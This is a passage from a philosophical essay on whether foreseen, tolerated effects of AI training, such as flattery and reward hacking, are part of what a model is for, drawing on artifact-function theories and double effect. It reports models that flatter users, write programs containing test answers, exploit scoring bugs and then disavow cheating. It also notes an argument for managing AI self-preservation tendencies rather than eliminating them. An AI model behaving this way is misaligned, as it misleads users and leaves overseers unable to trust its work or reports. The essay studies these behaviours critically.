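# Foreseen side effects and artifact function: does a designer's tolerance make an effect part of what a thing is for?

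## The question and the argument behind it

An artifact's function is what it is for. The fan in a laptop cools the processor and also hums. Its makers knew about both effects before they sold it, but only the cooling is its function. Philosophers of technology disagree about why. A common answer, given by intentionalist theories, is that an artifact's functions depend on what the people who design, make or use it intend it to do. The fan's makers intended it to cool the processor and only tolerated the noise.

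In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga uses the computer fan to illustrate what any account of function has to respect. Functions differ from accidental effects, such as the fan's noise. They also set a standard, so a fan malfunctions if it fails to cool the computer, but not if it fails to hum. And a function helps to explain why an artifact exists and has the structure it has. Laptops contain fans because fans cool, and the hum is no part of that explanation.

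Developers of AI models are sometimes in the fan maker's position. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with a method that it expects will make the model sometimes flatter people by telling them they are right when they are wrong. The company does not want this, but it judges the model useful anyway and releases it. Is flattering people then part of what the model is for, or is it more like the fan's hum?

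### How training produces flattery and cheating

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, a stage called pre-training. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers to instructions, and after that they use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company rates the model's responses to a prompt, then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several such signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

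A made-up case shows how much the weights can matter. An honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.66. If accuracy and approval count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training will push the model towards flattery. In both cases, the developers asked for accurate answers and satisfied users, and nobody asked for flattery.

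Scores like these are stand-ins for what people want, as Rogero (2026) points out at the start of *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing a set of tests stands in for working code. Where the stand-in differs from the real aim, a model can score highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. One of Rogero's examples is a boat in a virtual race that speeds in circles collecting bonus items and never finishes the course. Today's coding models do something similar when they write a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them.

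Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a user writes that they think they did something wrong, and the model replies that their actions make sense and that they did what was right for them. The researchers tested eleven models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of those cases.

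In the same researchers' experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. So a reward signal that draws on people's preferences can come to favour agreement without anyone deciding that it should. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's choices between answers supply the scores. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), this training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring answers that the model would already give.

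On that account sycophancy is a kind of reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies it as such, because the scoring system does not reliably distinguish real help from mere agreement and training exploits that weakness. But some of the sycophancy seems to have another source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before any training on human preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models were small by commercial standards, however, and one of them, OLMo 3, sided with users' stated opinions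 more often after later training, rising from 79.6% of the time after fine-tuning to 93.5% in its final version.

Which stage produces the flattery makes little difference to the question about function, because a developer who expects it to come from the example answers is in the same position as one who expects it to come from the scoring. If anything, the finding suggests that developers are more directly involved in producing the effect, since they choose the examples, whereas the preferences belong partly to users.

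### The argument

The case for counting these tendencies as functions has four steps:

1. An effect that designers intend an artifact to have is one of its functions.
2. Designers who knowingly accept an effect intend it.
3. Developers knowingly accept sycophancy and reward hacking in their models.
4. So sycophancy and reward hacking are functions of those models.

Knowing acceptance means going ahead with an action while expecting a certain effect and being prepared to put up with it. The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "intend" means the same thing in the first two. But people sometimes use "intentional" loosely, for anything a person did knowingly, while an intentionalist about artifacts may mean only what the designer was trying to get the thing to do. Someone who reads "intend" narrowly in the first premise and loosely in the second could believe both and still have no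 reason to believe the conclusion.

The fan poses a problem for the argument. Its makers knowingly accept the hum. If accepting an effect amounts to intending it, and intended effects are functions, then humming is a function of the fan, which is hard to believe. Anyone who defends the conclusion about AI has to either accept that humming is a function of the fan or explain how flattery differs from the hum.

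Flattery differs from laptop noise in several ways that might matter. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering model, whereas nobody prefers a laptop because it hums, and the researchers point out that developers have little incentive to curb a tendency that keeps users engaged. It is harder to believe that a company merely tolerates an effect that brings in business. Flattery may also be more closely related to the developer's aim of producing pleasing answers than noise is to cooling. And a company can keep a model in service long after the flattery becomes known, when it could retrain or withdraw the model. But each of these differences adds something to mere acceptance, so an argument that relied on them would no longer be the argument above.

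The next sections take the premises in turn. The first belongs to the philosophy of technology and the second to the philosophy of action, where the difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it supports the doctrine of double effect, the view that people may sometimes cause as a side effect a harm that they may not aim at. The third can be checked against documents, since developers publish some of what they know. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models.

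All three premises simplify by treating the developer as a single agent with a single set of intentions. In a real company, intentions are spread over many people. According to OpenAI, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but those who decided on the launch relied on the good reactions of trial users.

### What hangs on the answer

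If flattery is a function of a chatbot, then a chatbot that flatters is working properly, and an engineer who trains the flattery out removes part of what the chatbot is for. If flattery is not a function, it may be an unwanted by-product of a chatbot that does its job well, like the hum of a working fan. Or it may interfere with the job, in which case the chatbot is faulty, like a fan that does not cool.

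AI models have harmless by-products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one, a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The company had built a reward signal to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that signal scored answers that mentioned the creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. At first nobody at OpenAI knew this was happening, so they could not have accepted it. They knew by the time they tested GPT-5.5, and they added an instruction to reduce the mentions. An occasional goblin did not make the model's code worse, and it would be strange to say that goblins were part of what the model was for.

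Sycophancy fits the label "side effect" less well. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the company's goal for ChatGPT as helping people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities, and explains that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have "unintended side effects." The sycophancy may well have been unintended, but it does not follow that the product was otherwise doing its job. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-flattering one, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. If a chatbot is partly for helping people decide well, a model with this effect does that part badly. The coding model that copies out the test answers is a clearer case, since the user ends up without a working program.

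Some people would reject the distinction between functions and other effects. A popular slogan among writers on systems is that the purpose of a system is what it does. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting by assuming that a system's results are precisely what its designers built it to produce, so that "the machine is never broken." This can be a useful corrective for people who attend to mission statements and ignore results. But as an account of function, it rules out malfunction, because whatever a thing did would be what it was for. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten lists consequences of the slogan that look plainly false, such as that New York runs its buses to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide.

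The slogan has a better defence, though, which bears directly on AI developers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (the initials of the slogan), readers most often took it to mean roughly that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and people do not change it, we should consider that it may be succeeding at a hidden purpose that matters more to them. The blog's author agrees that this is worth considering but denies that it is the only possible explanation. On this reading, leaving a failure alone is evidence of an aim. The second premise of the argument is much stronger, since it makes accepting an effect a way of intending it, whatever the circumstances. The weaker claim allows that people may leave a failure in place because repair is expensive or nobody knows how to do it.

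A tendency can be a lasting feature of an artifact without being part of what the artifact is for. A laptop's processor gives off heat whenever it runs, for example, but the laptop is not for heating. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats AI systems as artifacts whose ends, like a bed's, come from the people who make and use them. Fourie argues that tendencies such as self-preservation and acquiring resources can follow from pursuing such an end over a long period, and that people should manage them as features of the system rather than as failures to eliminate. Even if these tendencies are features in this sense, they may not be part of what the system is for.

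### Blame and the model's own goals

Whether flattery is a function and whether the developer is to blame for it are separate questions. A carmaker who skimps on testing the brakes is to blame for crashes that happen when they fail to do what they are for, even though crashing is not a function of the car. Conversely, killing mice is the function of a mousetrap, and most people do not blame its maker for that. So a company that could prove flattery was never a function of its model would still be accountable for releasing it, and its critics can accuse it of carelessness without taking any view about functions.

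A model's function also leaves open what goals the model itself has, if it has any. A sheepdog's function on a farm is to move sheep, but the dog may want the chase. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) raises this question about AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found several of them exploiting bugs in its scoring code instead of solving the task. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it. Instructions made surprisingly little difference. In results that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR explains that the models seem misaligned with the user's goals. This is a claim about the models, so it could be true even if no one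 at the companies intended any cheating. In that case, on an intentionalist theory, a model could have a goal that is not among its functions.

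## Theories that ground an artifact's function in its designers' intentions

The argument's first premise is that an effect designers intend an artifact to have is one of its functions. On the simplest theory behind this premise, given by Artiga, an object has the function of doing something if and only if an agent designs, produces or uses it with the intention of doing that thing. In 1991, the philosopher Karen Neander described an artifact's function more fully as "the purpose or end for which it was designed, made" or, at a minimum, "put in place or retained by an agent." Bamford (2021) quotes this wording with approval in *Function and forethought in design*.

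A purpose or end is something a person aims at. The makers of the laptop fan did not design it to hum, so on Neander's definition humming is not one of its functions. Even the last part of her definition, which covers people who merely keep a thing, depends on what they keep it for.

John Searle reaches a similar result from a more general claim. *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) argues that people assign functions to objects, and that functions are never part of an object's physics. A piece of wood and metal has a certain mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, made it to be one or regard it as one. Searle gives no complete definition of function, but he holds that whenever the function of X is to do Y, X and Y belong to a system that purposes, goals and values help to define. For example, the heart both pumps and thumps, and we call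 pumping its function because we value survival. If people valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, thumping would be the heart's function and a noisier heart would be a better one.

On Searle's account, an effect that nobody values is not a function, even if someone clearly foresaw it. But he lets owners, buyers and sellers, as well as designers, assign functions. A developer may dislike flattery while some customers enjoy it and some investors like the revenue. Flattery might then be a function relative to those customers' and investors' interests, but not because the developer tolerated it.

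### Intentions as the source of a tool's purpose

Ruth Millikan introduced the term "proper function" for what a thing should do, rather than what it merely can do. A screwdriver's proper function is to turn screws, although many screwdrivers also open paint tins. Some proper functions come from a history of successful copying, as in selection theories. Others are derived, meaning that a thing takes its function from whatever produced it. In a passage that Searle quotes, Millikan explains that an item has a derived proper function F when it was produced by a device whose own proper function is F and which normally performs F by producing items of this sort.

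The "device" can be a state of mind. In an example that Juvshik's *Function Essentialism about Artifacts* borrows from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, a desire for food has the proper function of getting nourishment. In some environments the desire leads a person to invent a new hunting tool, which acquires this function through the inventor's intentions. This explains how the first tool of its kind can have a function before anyone has copied it.

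Now suppose the tool makes a noise that scares off songbirds the inventor likes to hear, and the inventor knew it would. The desire for food does not secure nourishment by scaring songbirds, and scaring them serves no other desire of the inventor's. The tool therefore has no derived function of scaring them, because on Millikan's account the producing state must achieve the effect *by means of* the tool, and a side effect does not meet that condition.

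Thomasson's own theory is about what makes an artifact the kind of thing it is. Koslicki (2023) reports in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority* that, for Thomasson, an artifact of kind K is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K. The maker must have a substantive concept of what Ks are that largely matches that of any earlier makers, and must intend to realise it by giving the object the relevant features. The inventor of a new kind has no earlier makers to match, and so cannot be wrong about which features are relevant, just as parents cannot be wrong about the name they are giving their child.

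On Thomasson's view, flattery would help to make something a chatbot only if it were part of the makers' concept of a chatbot, and makers can expect a model to flatter without conceiving of it as a flatterer. Thomasson also allows the relevant features to be structural, historical or aesthetic as well as functional. A sculptor may intend a statue to be bronze, for instance, though being bronze is not the statue's function. So makers can intend a feature without making it a function, even on a theory that gives them a great deal of authority.

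Koslicki thinks that Thomasson and others give makers too much authority. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell meant his device to help people who were hard of hearing, and later users turned it into a means of talking at a distance. If the maker's intention determines what a device is for, every telephone since has been a hearing aid. One reply, which the philosopher Simon Evnine has developed, is that the later users created a second kind of device when they repurposed Bell's. On this view they are makers too, so function still depends on makers' intentions.

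Another of Koslicki's objections concerns by-products. Deliberate work leaves behind sawdust, scrap metal and pollution, and theories based on an author's intention often don't settle how to classify these things. Koslicki counts that as a gap, but it also shows that foresight plays little part in such theories. A carpenter is certain that there will be sawdust, but nobody infers that the carpenter set out to create it.

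### Use plans

The most detailed intentionalist theory starts from plans instead of objects. A use plan is a series of considered actions, some of which involve handling objects, that a person takes to reach a goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes putting water in the pot and filling a filter with grounds. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) hold that designing consists mainly in constructing such a plan and communicating it to others, and only secondarily in describing any new object the plan requires.

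They call their account the ICE theory because, as Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, explain, it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories. (A causal-role theory identifies a part's function with what it contributes to a larger system.) In its concise form, the theory gives three conditions under which a person justifiably treats an item's capacity as its function, relative to a use plan and a body of supporting evidence:

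- **I.** The person believes that the item has the capacity, and that the plan reaches its goals partly because of it.
- **C.** The person can justify these beliefs with the evidence.
- **E.** The person has communicated the plan and testified to these beliefs, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds them.

An earlier, stricter wording of the last condition requires that the people who developed the plan intentionally selected the item for the capacity (reproduced in De Ridder, 2006, *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*).

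Houkes and Vermaas apply the theory to a known but unwanted effect. They write that the history of a use plan distinguishes a car's function of transporting people from "its polluting and noise-making features." Car designers know that cars pollute, but they do not believe that a car gets people to work because it pollutes, and they do not choose an engine for its fumes.

A chatbot is a less simple case. One plan for using it is to describe a quarrel, read its advice and decide what to do. A developer who expects flattery believes the model has the capacity to flatter, so the first half of condition I holds. But if the developer thinks flattery leads to worse decisions, the second half fails, and flattery is not a function relative to that plan.

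But condition I concerns what people believe, not what they like. A different plan might be to talk to the chatbot to feel encouraged before an exam. A developer might regret the flattery and still believe that this plan works partly because of it. If the developer has good evidence for that belief and tells users so, flattery meets the three conditions of the 2009 version. Under the older wording, it would also matter whether the developer had selected the model for its flattery.

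On this theory, functions are relative to plans. Houkes and Vermaas use the example of aspirin, which is a painkiller when taken in a high dose for a headache and a blood thinner when taken in a low dose every day. Flattery could likewise be a function of a chatbot in one plan and not in another. The company may have its own plan to offer the chatbot, keep people coming back and sell subscriptions. If its staff have reason to believe that flattery helps this plan, and pass that belief on to one another with the plan, they could justifiably treat flattery as a function relative to it. It would not be enough for them to know that the model flatters and put up with it.

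### The design brief

Greg Bamford, who works on architecture and design, comes closest to directly answering the question about tolerated effects. He defends the traditional view that an artifact's function is its intended use or effect. He adds that designers' intentions are, or should be, responses to a design brief, which sets out what the artifact has to achieve. A brief can be vague, incomplete or unwritten. Australia's consumer regulator tells sellers that products should do everything people would normally expect of them, and Bamford takes this to show that every product has an implied brief.

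The brief for an artifact A is a set of requirements R that A must satisfy under the conditions C that people expect when it comes into use. Some requirements concern what A should do. Bamford calls these the functional requirements, R<sub>F</sub>, and A's function is to satisfy R<sub>F</sub> under C. Other requirements concern how the client obtains A, such as its price and delivery date. These are not part of A's function, so going over budget does not make a house function badly.

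Designers also have to consider effects they don't intend. Train passengers put their feet on the seats, and some jump on them. No plan for using the seats includes this, but a sensible designer expects it and may choose tougher materials or a shape that is harder to jump on. A football stadium can suit its players, spectators and broadcasters while its noise and light spread into the neighbourhood, which may disturb residents and roosting birds. Bamford therefore divides the effects that designers expect into intended and unintended ones, and observes that some of the unintended ones are also unwanted, whether by users or by third parties. A design has to help bring about the intended effects and eliminate or control the unwanted ones.

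On this scheme, a train seat is not for jumping on, even though its designer foresaw that people would jump on it and shaped it accordingly. Likewise, a model is not for flattery if its developer expects flattery but does not aim at it. A developer who does nothing about the flattery has left part of the design work undone, but has not given the model an extra function.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers more highly, so one might object that users do want flattery. Bamford's mention of third parties helps answer this, because the same participants came away less willing to repair their relationship with someone they had quarrelled with. That person never used the chatbot and, like the stadium's neighbours, has reason to object to what it does.

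OpenAI has published something like a brief, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave and discourages sycophancy. If the Model Spec states the requirements, a flattering model fails to meet one of them, rather than just producing an effect that the brief left out. An engineer who reduced the flattery would bring the model closer to what its designers wanted, much as a builder might widen a doorway that was narrower than the client had asked for.

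A critic could answer that the reward signal is the real brief, because training responds to the scores and not to a document. This seems to confuse the requirement with the company's means of meeting it, which can be a poor one. A tailor's stretched tape measure does not change the size of coat the customer ordered. The critic has a better point about a company that knows its scoring favours flattery and leaves the scoring unchanged because the extra approval is good for business. Such a company may be working to a different brief from the one it publishes. Since Bamford accepts implied briefs, a published document is strong but not conclusive evidence of what designers intend.

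Bamford's scheme also depends on a narrow use of "intend," under which designers can expect an effect without intending it. Suppose a designer fits tougher seats, expects that a few passengers will jump on them anyway, and goes ahead. If knowingly accepting an effect were a way of intending it, as the argument's second premise has it, the designer would intend the jumping and the seat would have the function of a trampoline. Bamford does not argue against this broader use. He takes the narrow one for granted, as Houkes and Vermaas do with their polluting car. So anyone who borrows the first premise from these philosophers cannot assume that it still holds when "intend" covers every effect a designer knowingly accepts.

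Bamford's main historical example involves a good deal of toleration. In 1860, New York began to require large tenement houses without a fireproof internal stair to have outside balconies on each storey, connected by stairs. Many of these fire escapes were flimsy or blocked, and people climbing down had to pass the windows of burning apartments. Tenants mostly used them for storage, drying washing and, in cramped districts, sleeping outdoors, and magistrates were reluctant to punish anyone for it. But the escapes existed because the regulations required a way out of a burning building. Bamford concludes that escape remained their function throughout, even though other uses were tolerated for decades.

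### Designers against users

Beth Preston, a philosopher who studies material culture, argues that if a designer's purpose establishes the function of the thing designed, then a user's purpose must equally establish the function of the thing used. She cites Plato's remark that a flute-player knows which flutes respond well and tells the flute-maker what to make. On her view, the designer's role was traditionally just one aspect of the user's. If she is right, the first premise singles out designers arbitrarily, and a person who opens a chatbot hoping for praise has as good a claim to say what it is for as the company that trained it.

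Bamford replies that the issue is obligation, not privilege. Designers must serve users' purposes as the brief expresses them. A fire escape is for escaping from fire because occupants will want to use it for that if a fire breaks out. Designers and users therefore have good reason to agree on functions, and designers can settle them in advance. Australia's building code, for instance, requires exits with a total clear width of 1.25 metres for an open spectator stand that holds 120 people, and 3 metres for one that holds 280, whether or not anyone builds a stand of that size. If users decided what counted as an exit, a spectator who jumped over the railing to escape a fire would turn the railing into one, and the code would be useless.

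De Ridder describes another difference between the two. If his car does not start one morning, he can claim that it ought to, because he has reason to believe that competent engineers built it for transport. Suppose his car has also reliably lulled a child to sleep. He may feel let down if the child stays awake one day, but his claim that the car ought to have worked is much weaker, since it rests only on past experience. The same applies to chatbots. People used to compliments may miss them after an update, but they could not complain that the product had stopped working, as they could if it no longer answered questions.

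Bamford's reply is most convincing when users' purposes are clear and stable, but chatbot users sometimes seem to want incompatible things. Still, people who rate a flattering answer as higher in *quality* presumably want a good answer and mistake flattery for one. If asked to write the brief, most would probably ask for good advice. Preston's objection still applies to people who knowingly want flattery, but in their case the function would come from what users seek, not from what developers tolerate.

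### Intended effects that are not functions

The objections to the argument so far concern effects that designers do not intend. But the first premise also covers every effect they do intend, and it may count too many even of those as part of an artifact's function.

An unwelcome effect can be a function if designers put it there for a reason. The roar of a petrol engine is a by-product, but electric cars are so quiet at low speed that makers add a sound to warn pedestrians. The makers may wish the sound were unnecessary, and people who live on the street may dislike it. Making it is still a function of the car's loudspeaker, and a car that stayed silent would have a fault. Similarly, if a company deliberately trained a model to flatter in order to keep its customers, a developer's regret about the flattery would not settle whether flattery was one of the model's functions.

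Planned obsolescence is harder to classify. Suppose a manufacturer chooses a filament that will burn out after 1,000 hours so that people have to buy more bulbs. The manufacturer intends the burnout as a means to further sales, rather than merely foreseeing it. If every intended effect is a function, a bulb that burns out at 1,000 hours is working properly and one that lasts 5,000 hours is malfunctioning, yet no customer would consider the second bulb defective. De Ridder notes in passing that someone might see wearing out as part of a light bulb's proper function. He leaves the point open, but treats it as uncontroversial that a worn-out bulb is still for giving light.

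A defender of the first premise could accept the odd result and explain it by saying that the bulb has one function for the customer and another for the manufacturer, whose plan depends on its failing. Bamford partly allows for this when he remarks that designers are also users, to the extent that a brief expresses their own ambitions. But on this view, we can't use a bulb's function to judge whether it is a good bulb until we specify whose plan is in question.

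The alternative is to narrow the premise so that only effects designers intend *as what the thing is for* are functions. This excludes the bulb's burning out and keeps the warning sound. It also comes close to saying that functions are the effects designers intend as functions, which is true but not very informative. The theories of Bamford and of Houkes and Vermaas give the narrower premise some content. The effect has to be one that the brief requires of the artifact, or one through which the use plan that designers pass on to users achieves its goal, and burning out is neither.

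With the premise in that form, it would no longer be enough to show that developers who accept a model's flattery intend it. They would have to accept it as part of what the model is for, and people who put up with a nuisance do not usually think of it that way.

Searle's example of oars makes the step harder still. Oars are for rowing, and to row is to press on the water with a lever that turns about a fixed point, but he denies that oars are for pressing on the water in this way. On his view, a true statement of function can become false when we redescribe the same activity. If so, a company could build a model to give answers that people like, and giving such an answer might amount to flattery in some conversations, without flattery being the model's function. The example is open to dispute, since an engineer might say that oars are for pushing against water. But even the engineer is choosing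 a description that explains how oars work.

### Functions that nothing can perform

The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet that people wear to protect themselves from the evil eye. There is no evil eye, so no nazar has ever protected anyone from it, but most people would still say that the amulet is for protection. Artiga adds the case of an inventor who announced in 2013 that he had built a time machine. Newspapers doubted that the machine could do what he claimed, but they generally didn't doubt that this was its function. Bamford mentions lotions for baldness that failed to grow hair. They also failed to make men taller, but only the failure to grow hair counts against them, because that is what their makers and users intended them to do.

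These cases suggest that an intention can give an artifact a function even if the effect never occurs. Researchers have repeatedly measured flattery in models, but it is unclear whether anyone intends it. If an intentionalist theory is correct, further measurements can help resolve this only as evidence of what developers knew. A model that flattered in every conversation would be no closer to having flattery as a function than one that flattered occasionally.

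Some philosophers think a designer's intention alone is not enough to give an artifact its function. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. A theory that defines function as whatever the designer intended would make the result a spacecraft. De Ridder prefers the ICE theory because its condition C requires a justified belief that the artifact can do the job. He amends condition I to say that the item has *or should have* the capacity, so that a telephone is still for making calls after a practical joker has removed its microphone.

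Preston accepts what she calls phantom functions. In her later work, an artifact's proper function is the effect that best explains how people have used and reproduced things of its type, whether or not the effect ever occurs. Bamford replies that an effect that never occurs explains nothing by itself. On Bamford's account, hair lotion sells because people hope it will grow hair, so the explanation still depends on intentions.

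Koslicki suggests, more radically, that if an amulet's maker and all its wearers are under an illusion, perhaps neither has the authority to say what sort of thing it is, and we might do better to class it as jewellery. She wants an account based more on the object and less on the people who make and use it. Such an account could give more weight to what chatbots do, but it would no longer be intentionalist, and the argument would lose its first premise.

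### Faults that consist in doing too much

Flattery may be a fault even if it is not a function. People usually think of a malfunction as a failure to do something, as when a fan does not cool. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, call this a dysfunction and distinguish it from a *misfunction*, in which an artifact may do what it should but also has unintended and undesirable effects. One of their examples is a film camera that took good pictures but could overheat and burn the person holding it. Another is an oven that cooked well but scorched the kitchen floor because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield.

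Floridi and his co-authors treat the demand that a camera should not burn people as a constraint on how it performs its function, not as a component of the function. The alternative is to say that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, which would mean that the hot camera fails at its function. They object that such a description would never be complete, because it would also have to mention foul smells, smoke, distracting noises, interference with other appliances and so on.

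They then consider effects that designers know about. Engineers are well aware that cars pollute, and they build them anyway. Floridi and colleagues say that the pollution is foreseeable but not intended, and they do not conclude that cars are for polluting. What they want to know is whether a polluting car has a fault. Their answer depends on whether the effect is avoidable. A type of artifact misfunctions if and only if it meets three conditions:

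1. Using things of that type typically produces a certain side effect.
2. The side effect gives people a reason not to use them.
3. There are, in principle, comparable types with the same function that do not produce it.

The alternatives have to be about as useful, and available without extraordinary effort. By this standard, an ordinary petrol car's pollution was a regrettable feature rather than a misfunction when nothing comparable could replace the car. It may come to count as a misfunction as clean cars become widely available at similar prices. In both cases, the pollution would be a foreseen effect but not a function.

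Flattery meets the first two conditions fairly easily. Cheng and colleagues found it in all eleven models they tested, and its effect on people's judgement is a reason to avoid a model that flatters. On the third condition, their experiments included a non-flattering version, which suggests that flattery is at least partly avoidable. Participants preferred the flattering version, so a company might argue that the two are not comparable, but that preference is weak evidence of usefulness if the chatbot's job is to advise people. Reward hacking may be harder to avoid, since METR achieved little by instructing models not to cheat.

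Whether these tendencies are misfunctions depends on how we describe the model's job. If the job is to converse, with accuracy as a constraint on how, a flattering chatbot does its job but also does something undesirable. Flattery makes the chatbot worse at its job if that job is to give accurate advice. Reward hacking in code is more clearly a failure to do the job than an undesirable addition to it.

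Floridi and colleagues define an individual item as dysfunctioning if it is less reliable or effective than one justifiably expects of its type. They also argue that an individual copy of a program can neither dysfunction nor misfunction, and that a type of program can misfunction only under narrow conditions. On their view, if software does the wrong thing, the mistake lies in its design. This fits AI models in that every copy of a model has the same tendency to flatter, so no copy is defective relative to the others.

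De Haas and Houkes (2025) point out in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that the claim would also give software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the creators of other artifacts. They trace the argument to two presuppositions about software and its creators, one of which they call "complete control." That presupposition is especially doubtful for AI models. Engineers write the training program, but training produces much behaviour that nobody wrote, as OpenAI found with its goblins. A developer may still be responsible for such behaviour once it is known, but calling it a design error makes it sound more deliberate than it was.

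### Values that nobody intended

A related debate is whether technology can embody values, as a sea dike might embody safety. In *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014), Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argued that it can, but only if designers intended the artifact to serve the value and the design is capable of serving it. An artifact does not embody a value that it promotes or damages purely as a side effect. They treat values much as intentionalists treat functions. On their account, a chatbot that encouraged self-righteousness by accident would not embody self-righteousness.

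In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* (2021), Michael Klenk objected that tying an artifact's values to its designers' intentions makes those values hard to discover, because outsiders cannot inspect what the designers had in mind. He also objected that it leaves no room for the values to change after the design is finished. He instead bases an artifact's values on the actions it makes more likely in given circumstances. By that standard, a chatbot that makes people less inclined to apologise might embody a value that nobody at the company holds.

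Even if Klenk is right about values, an artifact can encourage something without being for it, as a comfortable sofa encourages people to skip the gym. But his complaint about hidden intentions applies equally to intentionalist theories of function. If what a chatbot is for depends on what its developers were trying to achieve, outsiders have to infer that from the company's documents, incentives and conduct, and the company's own statements are only part of the evidence.

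## The difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it

The argument's second premise is that designers who knowingly accept an effect intend it. Bamford, like Houkes and Vermaas, assumes the opposite, but other philosophers have defended the premise. Most of the debate comes from ethics, where people ask whether it is permissible to cause a death that one foresees but does not aim at.

### The doctrine of double effect

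In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had held that private individuals may not. Aquinas replied, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended, while the other is beside the intention." The blow that saves the defender's life also kills the attacker. Aquinas considered the blow lawful if the defender intends only to save himself and uses no more force than he needs. He did not think that intending a death was always wrong. As Sharifzadeh (2022) notes in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics*, Aquinas allowed soldiers and others with public authority to intend to kill for the common good.

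Later theologians turned his remarks into a general principle. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that they expect to have both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action is in itself good or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

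The usual illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, quotes Michael Bratman's version. A terror bomber plans to bomb a school so that the children's deaths will terrify the population and weaken the enemy. A tactical bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant, knowing that his bombs will also kill the children in the school next door. He has worried about this a great deal and concluded that destroying the plant is worth it. Defenders of the doctrine of double effect think that the tactical bomber's raid may be permissible and the terror bomber's is not, even if both pilots are equally certain of causing the same number of deaths.

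Di Nucci rejects the doctrine. He argues that if both pilots believe either attack would weaken the enemy, the terror bomber acts wrongly by choosing to target children when she could have targeted a factory. If the pilots hold different beliefs about what would work, the tactical bomber might also have targeted the children if she had thought it would help. These objections concern the moral weight of the distinction. The argument about function relies only on the fact that one pilot is trying to kill children and the other is trying to destroy a factory. Di Nucci's second point also applies to AI developers, since a company that does not aim at flattery might have done so if flattery had been more profitable. That would reflect badly on the company, but it would not mean that the company intends to flatter.

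Calling an effect unintended does not excuse anyone for causing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people often misread the doctrine on this point. A doctor may have good enough reason to give a dying patient a dose of morphine that he expects to shorten her life. But he could not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose and say he only meant to stop the pain. People who cause harm as a side effect must also look for less harmful alternatives, and the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that they must accept some risk or loss themselves to reduce the harm. A company that released a model that flattered users, without trying to make it more honest, could fail to meet these requirements even if it did not intend the flattery.

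Regret doesn't make an effect unintended. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life may deeply regret the loss, but she still intends to remove the leg.

### Three marks of an intention

People can regret what they intend, so their feelings are a poor guide to their intentions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman looks at how people plan. He observes that people settle some matters in advance because they don't have time to work everything out at the moment of action, and because they need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities.

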